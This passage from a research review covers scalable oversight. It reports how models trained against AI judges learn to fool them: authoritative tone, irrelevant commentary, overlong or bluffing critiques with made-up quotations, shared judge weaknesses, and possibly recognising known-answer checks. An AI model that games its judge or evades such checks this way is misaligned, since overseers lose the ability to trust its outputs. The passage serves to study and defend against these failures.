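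Wang also trained both models with the right answers as the reward, to check whether they could have learned more from a perfect judge. The larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be due to chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may be weak evidence about that judge. But its accuracy collapsed only under the weakest judges, not with this reward.

Wang's measure of how deeply training fooled a judge is

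h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F is the share late in training. If h is 0.5, the judge has come to accept half of the kinds of wrong answer it would once have rejected. Within each family, the larger judge had a lower h. But with judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, so a developer can't choose a judge by size alone. A better guide was how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, which had a rank correlation of −0.69 with h.

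How well a judge resists being fooled may depend mostly on its own ability or on its ability relative to the model it judges. If relative ability matters most, a judge that is safe today may fail against next year's model, even on the same problems. One planned comparison counts against this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it was fooled 3.5 times sooner in training. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

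The experiment also had only one judge smaller than the model being trained, and that judge was about as good at the problems as the model. Developers are more worried about judges that are clearly weaker than the model. All of Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool than the judges a leading company would use.

### Training with an opposing critic

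An opponent could make up for some of a judge's weaknesses. In an early test, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained, while training consultants, which argue without an opponent, brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the training could not teach the model to choose better answers.

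Kenton and colleagues, whose scoring of solvers and critics is described at the start of this report, let the solver choose its own answer. They used competition-style mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which was not updated during training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
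| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers, or about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they concede that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

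With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. Its solutions relied increasingly on an authoritative tone and on commentary unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge never changed. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so not having to stop training at the right moment matters more than two extra points.

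But the critic could also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

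They contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The solver could still improve because a judge that wrongly rejects many correct solutions can still reject wrong ones more often. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less to learn. Even so, a developer who looked only at the solver's accuracy would have missed how unreliable the verdicts had become.

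Kenton and colleagues found that telling critics to be honest didn't help. They instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training, but by the end both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded. The reward could also override bad instructions. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

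The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Hacking became faster, but letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique. The extra round did not help the normal judge. The weak judge's debates were unpleasant to read: critics bluffed and made up quotations, and solvers replied with accusations. Because the extra round still improved the verdicts, a debate's tone is an unreliable guide to whether it is working.

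When solvers were trained on a fifth of the problems, those that learned from the correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. Those that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in the rewards they earned. This may help explain why models hack judges so readily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a tactic that a model learns on a few badly judged questions may carry over to many others.

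### When a weak judge stops checking

How much a critic helps also depends on what the judge does with the critique. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 without training any models. In five pairings of a stronger arguer with a weaker judge, the judge labeled solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles as right or wrong. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

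In three pairings, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over a consultancy in which the model defended its own answer, and judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a correct solution. Those judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critique to read. One of them checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarized what each side had claimed.

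At least on the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't help the judge as adding a critic did, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from giving the judge more to read. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. This seems to conflict with Kenton's experiment, where the weakened judge did better when the solver could reply. But Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on untrained arguers, and a reply may matter more once a critic has learned to bluff.

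*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update that added mathematics, found a benefit in five of eight pairings. The other three were again among the weakest. With so few pairings, it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from that of the models' general ability.

Weak judges may judge more accurately when the arguers try to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models discuss 620 difficult questions that they had answered differently. In debates, each model had to defend its first answer. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with cooperation and 49.2% with debate.

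Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different ability, using one pair of arguers. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. They suggest that strong judges can learn from a conflict that only confuses weak ones. These differences are averages over a few combinations of judge and question set, so they might not hold for other models.

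Little of the weak judges' gain came from their judging. The arguers reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one judge then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. A judge who always trusted the better of the two arguers would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than in the cooperative version. With the pair of arguers that Jiang and colleagues used to compare judges, judges did better after reading two independent cases (59.3%) than after cooperation (56.5%) or debate (52.2%).

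Cooperation also relies on arguers that try to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train the arguers on the judge's verdicts. If they had, and the judge accepted nearly everything the two arguers agreed on, the arguers could have learned to agree on any answer, correct or not.

### Changing the judge

The most obvious remedy for judge hacking is a stronger judge, and Wang's results support it within each family of models. But a stronger judge can also lead to more sophisticated hacking. Wang cites research in which models still hacked more accurate checkers of mathematics, and an experiment on tasks without checkable answers in which the judges reasoned before deciding. Models trained against those judges scored well even with a separate, trusted judge, but partly by producing misleading outputs.

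The procedure can matter as much as the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) kept false positives at zero during training by changing how the judge reached its verdict. According to Wang, Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer first. This prevents a fluent solution from swaying the judge, but it requires a judge who can solve the problem, and oversight games are supposed to help with problems the judge can't solve. Some other changes backfired. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose the better of two solutions, hacking became faster, and asking the solver to number its steps lowered its peak accuracy.

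It isn't clear whether an opposing critic has to keep learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge rated highest. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the most successful critiques improved it little further. Selection can only find tactics the model already uses occasionally, so it may underestimate what a critic could learn from training.

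Rotating judges should help if a trick that works on one judge fails on the next. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger ones sometimes did. Zhou, however, found that errors carried over between families of judges. Neither trained a model against a rotating set of judges, so direct evidence on whether rotation helps is missing.

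A simple calculation with invented figures suggests where rotating judges would help most. Suppose a trick persuades the first judge 95% of the time, and the model is assigned the first or second judge at random. Both judges accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of honest mistakes.

| Problem | Honest attempts that are correct | Honest attempts accepted | The trick pays if the second judge accepts it more than |
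|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 77% | 59% of the time |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 5% of the time |

On easy problems, the model still does better by being honest even if the trick fools the second judge half the time. On hard problems, where developers most need oversight, almost any weakness the two judges share is enough to make the trick worthwhile. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so rotating among them may offer less protection than it seems to.

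Refreshing a judge means retraining or replacing it after it has started to fail. According to Wang, one team retrained a judge to resist meaningless strings that had flipped its verdicts, and this removed the sudden rises in false acceptances. Such strings are easy to recognize once found, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum is much harder to train against because it looks like any other solution. Developers would also have to notice that the judge was failing. They could detect this with problems whose answers are known, by checking whether the judge accepted more of the model's answers when no more of them were right. But few of these problems exist for tasks like planning an experiment, and a model might learn to recognize them.
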